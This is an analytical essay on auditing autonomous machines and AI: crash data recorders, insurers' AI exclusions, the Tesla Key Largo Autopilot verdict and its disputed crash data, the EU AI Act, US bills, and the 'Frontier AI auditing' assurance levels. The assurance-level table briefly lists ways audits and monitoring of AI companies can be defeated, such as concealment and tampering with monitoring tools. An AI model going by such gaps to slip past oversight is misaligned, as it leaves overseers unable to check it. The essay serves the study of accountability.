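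The name "black box" is also a little misleading, because the recorder covers only software versions, configuration and a few values such as mileage. If a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, the recorder could help show that the car was running the version the company had tested, which matters a great deal to an auditor. It would not show whether the car saw the pedestrian or why it failed to brake. Falco and Siegel leave sensor data and commands for later, when cars have better computers.

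### A recorder that researchers have tested

Setiadji, Anthi and colleagues (2025), in *WIP*, built a car data recorder that works more like a flight recorder. It continuously logs the messages that modules send each other, along with the time and location from GPS. Ordinary crash recorders in cars save data only when an event such as a collision triggers them, and the specification the paper cites calls for just 20 seconds of readings. The team built the device from a small hobby computer and other shop-bought parts for less than £120.

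The researchers tested the recorder in the laboratory, using a truck-driving video game to supply the data for a real instrument panel, which produced about 500 messages a second. In a separate stress test, the recorder lost nothing at 1,000 messages a second. At 2,000 it lost between one and 20 messages in seven of nine runs. At 3,000 it lost as many as 520 in one run and also logged some anomalous messages, and the researchers don't know where those came from. They call the performance "robust" up to 2,000 messages a second. That is generous for a device that courts might rely on, because a single lost message could be the command to brake.

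The recorder also tries to check that each module is genuine. In the exchange that Setiadji and colleagues print, the module sends a challenge, the recorder answers it, and the module then reports its software version. Only the recorder has to prove that it holds the secret, so a fake module could accept any answer and report the version the recorder expects. In one of their trials, a fake module completed the exchange, and only its incorrect version number exposed it.

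Setiadji and colleagues leave protecting the log from tampering to future work, while Falco and Siegel concentrate on it. A manufacturer could combine the two approaches by logging the messages with the newer device and regularly writing a hash of the log to a blockchain. Even then, the messages would show that the car braked late but not necessarily what its cameras had detected. To record that, the car would also have to save the output of its driving software.

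### Investigators, near misses and public data

People still have to interpret the recorded data, so Falco and colleagues want investigation agencies that the public trusts. They also expect each industry to need its own kind of recorder. A medical device should log every key press with the time and its sensor readings. Trading firms already record each trade, but may also have to record how a machine contributed to the decision.

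In Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021), Falco said that failures produce "a lot of shoulder shrugs". He argued that even fairly cheap products such as robot lawnmowers can and should have recorders. The £120 prototype seems plausible for a car, but it would be a noticeable part of a lawnmower's price unless mass production made the parts much cheaper.

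According to the 2021 paper, there is good evidence that reporting near misses and acting on them improves safety. Near misses give investigators a chance to find a fault before it hurts anyone. But companies would mostly be reporting on themselves, and a company that looks hard for near misses will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't. An auditor could reduce this problem by searching a sample of the raw recordings for near misses the company left out.

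Falco and colleagues want to go further than aviation does in publishing data. Airlines and crews disclose individual incidents voluntarily, the research organisation MITRE compiles the data, and a joint safety team decides how much of the combined analysis to make public. Falco and colleagues would require anonymised data to be published so that independent researchers could study it and other manufacturers could learn from it. According to Stanford HAI, this would include information from interviews. The paper doesn't address the risk that an engineer or a nurse might say less in an interview if they expect it to be made public.

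Published counts are also easy to misread. Setiadji and colleagues cite US figures of 3,979 incidents between 2019 and 2024 involving vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 2,146 of them, Waymo for 415 and General Motors for 219. These figures aren't enough to compare the companies' safety, because they leave out how far each company's vehicles drove. A company with 2,000 crashes in a billion miles would have half the crash rate of one with 400 in 100 million. A public database would therefore need each operator's mileage as well as its accidents, but there are so few large operators that the mileage alone could identify them.

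## Who would make companies accept audits, and has it happened?

A company can decline an audit unless someone with power over the company requires one. Falco and colleagues name three groups with that power: insurers, who can refuse to cover a machine; courts, which can award damages to people it harms; and government agencies, which can fine its maker or shut it down.

### Insurers and the tyre repair

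Most companies rely on insurance to manage risk, so Falco and colleagues expect audits to spread widely if insurers demand them. An insurer could ask for a risk assessment and continuous logs before covering a machine, and could require certification for larger risks such as a fleet of autonomous cars. The insurer would then learn how risky the company's systems are and, after an accident, what went wrong.

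Falco and colleagues call the problem of establishing an accident's cause and cost "attribution risk". In their example, a self-driving car gets a flat tyre, a local garage repairs it, the repair throws off the car's sensors, and the car crashes. The garage, the manufacturer and the owner may each have a different insurer, and each insurer would prefer another to pay.

Suppose the repair leaves the front camera pointing one degree to the left of where the software assumes it points. At 50 metres, that is an error of about 0.9 metres, so the software could place a pedestrian on the pavement who is actually at the edge of the road. A log of software versions, like the one Falco and Siegel designed, would not show this fault, because the garage changed no code and every hash is the same as before the repair.

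Logging the stored calibration settings wouldn't help either, because they still describe where the camera used to point. The car would have to measure the camera's real angle, perhaps against a target at the garage, and log the result with the date. If the log shows an error of zero on Monday and one degree on Wednesday, the garage that repaired the tyre on Tuesday probably caused it. The manufacturer might still share the blame, because a car that has measured such an error shouldn't keep driving.

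Falco and colleagues also want a "chain of custody", in which everyone who works on the car is insured and accredited. That would make attribution easier, but the owner would need an insured, accredited garage even to fix a flat tyre.

### Insurers can also walk away

An insurer can exclude a risk it doesn't understand, and shared software gives it a reason to do so even when robots are audited. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 care robots, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million claim. If the robots fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 20. If they all fail together because of one bad update, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Claims average $10 million a year in both cases, but a $1 billion loss in one year could bankrupt the insurer. An audit might halve the chance of a bad update,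 but it wouldn't reduce the loss if one happened.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes the same worry about a factory's AI vision system. A badly calibrated system can pass an entire defective production run and cause thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on.

For years, ordinary policies covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI. That began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes harms such as defamation. In July, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said that more and more insurers were asking state regulators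 for permission to use the forms, but nobody yet knew how widely they would use them. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

It isn't clear how many of the machines in the 2021 paper these exclusions affect. Lyons reports that the broadest form defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". A care robot that chats with residents about their pills probably fits this definition. An insurer might argue that the robot's grip is also a "response", though the robot's maker would surely disagree. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad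 exclusions.

Other insurers have started to sell explicit AI cover. CFC added it to its intellectual property policy in September (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Dedicated AI policies were becoming more common by October (Snape, 2026, *Does AI need its own insurance market?*). But Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that the market is split and has no clear standard. Allen (2026) proposes four government interventions to build a stronger market in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

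The company closest to the 2021 plan is AIUC, which combines insurance for AI agents with a standard for their security and reliability. It has raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a blog post by an adviser on AI governance. The standard could serve as an audit. Neely gives that role to the premium, writing that "the premium becomes the audit", but an insurer can set a premium without examining anything. AIUC is also young and insures software agents, so it is weak evidence that insurers will demand audits of cars or care robots.

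### How a court could require an audit

Courts could push companies to accept audits without a new law. When a machine hurts someone, the victim can sue and argue that the company fell below the *standard of care*, the level of caution a court expects. If other careful companies have their systems audited, the victim's lawyer can argue that this one should have too. Once a few courts have accepted that argument, companies that skip audits run a greater risk of having to pay damages.

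Courts can hold a company liable for failing to take a precaution even before its whole industry has adopted it. In a 1932 American case, judges held a tugboat owner liable because its tugs lacked working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

Falco and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian its sensors failed to recognise. A court might decide that such a car needs a "guardian driver" in the front seat who can take over. If the technology improves, the court might instead expect the company to keep its training data up to date.

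But lawsuits can also make companies afraid of audits. If an audit report lists a hazard, a victim's lawyer can use it to help prove that the company knew about the danger. A company that never looked for hazards can plead ignorance, though a court may find that it should have known.

### The Key Largo crash

The most relevant case so far concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to pay attention. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

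In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

McGee was in effect the guardian driver from the 2021 paper, but he was looking for his phone. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prepared for drivers like him. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they said the car needed a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

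The verdict did not make audits part of the standard of care. These claims were about the car's features and warnings, and Florida's tests for a defective design are whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Still, a risk assessment before release is the natural place to consider what happens when a driver looks away, and an auditor could have asked to see Tesla's assessment of that risk.

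### The missing crash data

The case is a better test of the audit trail. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers almost immediately after the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion, which was normal practice. The snapshot contained what the cameras had detected. The victims' lawyers wanted this data, but Tesla told them it didn't have it.

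In 2024 the lawyers recovered the Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. This is hard to reconcile with a Tesla software engineer's testimony that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy.

The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned him.

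Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay for retrieving it. One person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict".

The recorder in this case worked, but the company being sued controlled the recording. Writing a hash of the snapshot to a blockchain, as in Falco and Siegel's design, could have proved that a copy matched the original, but it couldn't have restored a deleted file. An auditor could address this by picking past crashes at random and checking whether the company can produce the complete data for each one within, say, a week. That would have helped here, and it will be even more useful in future because the hacker says Tesla has since tightened its controls and he could no longer extract such data.

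### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling could matter more for other companies than the verdict did, because a jury's decision sets no precedent.

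The Chamber and three other trade groups support Tesla. One of their arguments is that Florida courts typically don't allow punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product met all the industry's standards. If the appeals court agrees, proof of compliance could have saved Tesla $200 million, and an independent audit is a good way to get that proof.

But the audit would be only as good as the standards it used. According to the Chamber, none of the three missing features was industry custom in 2019, so an auditor who checked the car against custom would have passed it. Custom lagged behind what was already possible. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a system that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways.

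The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members represent nearly 63% of the US property and casualty insurance market, was among the groups that signed the brief. The association asked the court to reduce the claims, whereas Falco and colleagues had hoped that insurers facing large claims would demand audits.

If the verdict stands, the Chamber wants a smaller award. Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The Chamber calculates that limit from Tesla's share of the compensation, which gives $127.7 million, but Bloom calculated it from the full $129 million, which gives $387 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict or cut the award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

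Advertising also played a part in the award. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a law firm's analysis from the defence side, says the court let the jury consider punitive damages partly because of how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. An auditor who reads only the engineering documents would miss the marketing. A rule requiring the company's advertisements to match the limits in its risk assessment would be easy to add.

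### Paying victims without a trial

Falco and colleagues also suggest that courts could support a system like workers' compensation, which pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault. Victims would be paid sooner, and companies would have less reason to hide mistakes, so they could document these in an audit and learn from them.

Speed is a good argument for this, since the Key Largo crash happened in 2019 and the case was still in court in 2026. But without the threat of a large verdict, companies would have less reason to pay for an audit. The system could restore some of that pressure by charging companies more if they have many accidents and less if they pass audits. It would also need investigators with the power to demand crash data, because victims could no longer request it through a lawsuit. Falco and colleagues don't say who would pay for the system or how it would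 set its charges.

### Should governments use incentives or orders?

Governments have the most direct power to make companies accept audits, but Falco and colleagues would rather begin with incentives while regulators are still learning about the risks. They suggest tax benefits like those for renewable energy, and subsidies that depend on passing an audit. They model the subsidies on the 2009 US stimulus package, which paid doctors and hospitals for electronic health records if they made "meaningful use" of them. From 2015, that programme also cut Medicare payments to those who didn't comply.

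Incentives are flawed because the most careful companies are the most likely to accept them. If a tax credit covers half the cost of an audit, a robot maker that expects to pass will probably take the credit, but one that suspects its robot grips too hard would rather lose it than have an auditor confirm the problem.

Their preference for incentives also conflicts with their call for "mandatory, responsible public disclosure" of anonymised accident data. If audits are voluntary, a company can choose not to keep an audit trail, and then it has little to disclose. A duty to publish would even give it a reason to record less. Governments could avoid this by requiring every operator to record and report accidents, and using incentives only for the rest of the audit. Agencies might be able to do some of this without new legislation since, as Falco and colleagues point out, agencies can reinterpret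 existing laws.

### Europe's mandates and America's bills

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to log events automatically, and their providers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

These duties resemble the audit trail and risk assessments in the 2021 paper, but the paper did not inspire them. The European Commission's draft of April 2021, which Falco and colleagues cite, already contained both.

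The assessment is often not independent, because providers assess their own systems for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as software that screens job applicants. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices and possibly care robots, gets an outside check. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from these duties because the EU regulates them under separate laws, so the Act does little for many of the machines that motivated the 2021 paper.

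The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major proposals in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI models. None was law as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

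Like the 2021 proposal, the bills would have outsiders examine AI systems. But they would rely on a single large regulator, whereas Falco and colleagues preferred many small boards, one for each industry.

### AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI auditing*, published in January 2026, Miles Brundage of the institute AVERI and 47 co-authors say they want outside experts, working as private auditors, to examine the companies that build the most capable AI models, including how they make decisions and protect their systems from theft. Two of the co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such audits.

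Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) requires a longer and deeper audit than the one below it:

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Outside tests of the model, company statements, some internal documents | Deliberate concealment; staff who ignore written policies |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Repeats of the company's own tests, internal records, wider staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
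| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A large AI company could easily afford this, but for a firm that sells 100 care robots, even the cheapest audit would add at least $3,000 per robot.

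The Tesla case shows why the levels are useful, although they were designed for a different kind of company. An AAL-1 auditor who asked Tesla for the Key Largo snapshot would probably have believed that Tesla didn't have it. An AAL-2 auditor might have discovered the mistake by checking a sample of crashes, but only if the sample included Key Largo. An AAL-3 auditor could have searched Tesla's servers for the snapshot.

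Under the 2021 scheme, all three auditors might have written "compliant" or "non-compliant" without saying how thoroughly they had checked. Attaching an assurance level to each finding would be a simple way to combine the two ideas.

Brundage's group also specifies what an auditor may access, which Falco and colleagues don't. *Frontier AI auditing* lists model weights, incident reports, meeting notes and records of computing use, among other things, and recommends secure rooms or monitored devices for the most sensitive material. It says the auditor should assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason. It also says findings should lapse when the facts behind them change, which would deal with a retrained model better than a 12-month certificate does.

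None of this gives auditors the power to enter an unwilling company. Brundage and his co-authors therefore recommend that governments require audits from AI companies that sell to them, especially in health and defence, and make frontier companies carry explicit insurance for AI risks. This resembles the conditional subsidies in the 2021 paper. A government department could often write an audit requirement into its next contract without waiting for Congress, but a company that doesn't want the contract could still refuse the audit.
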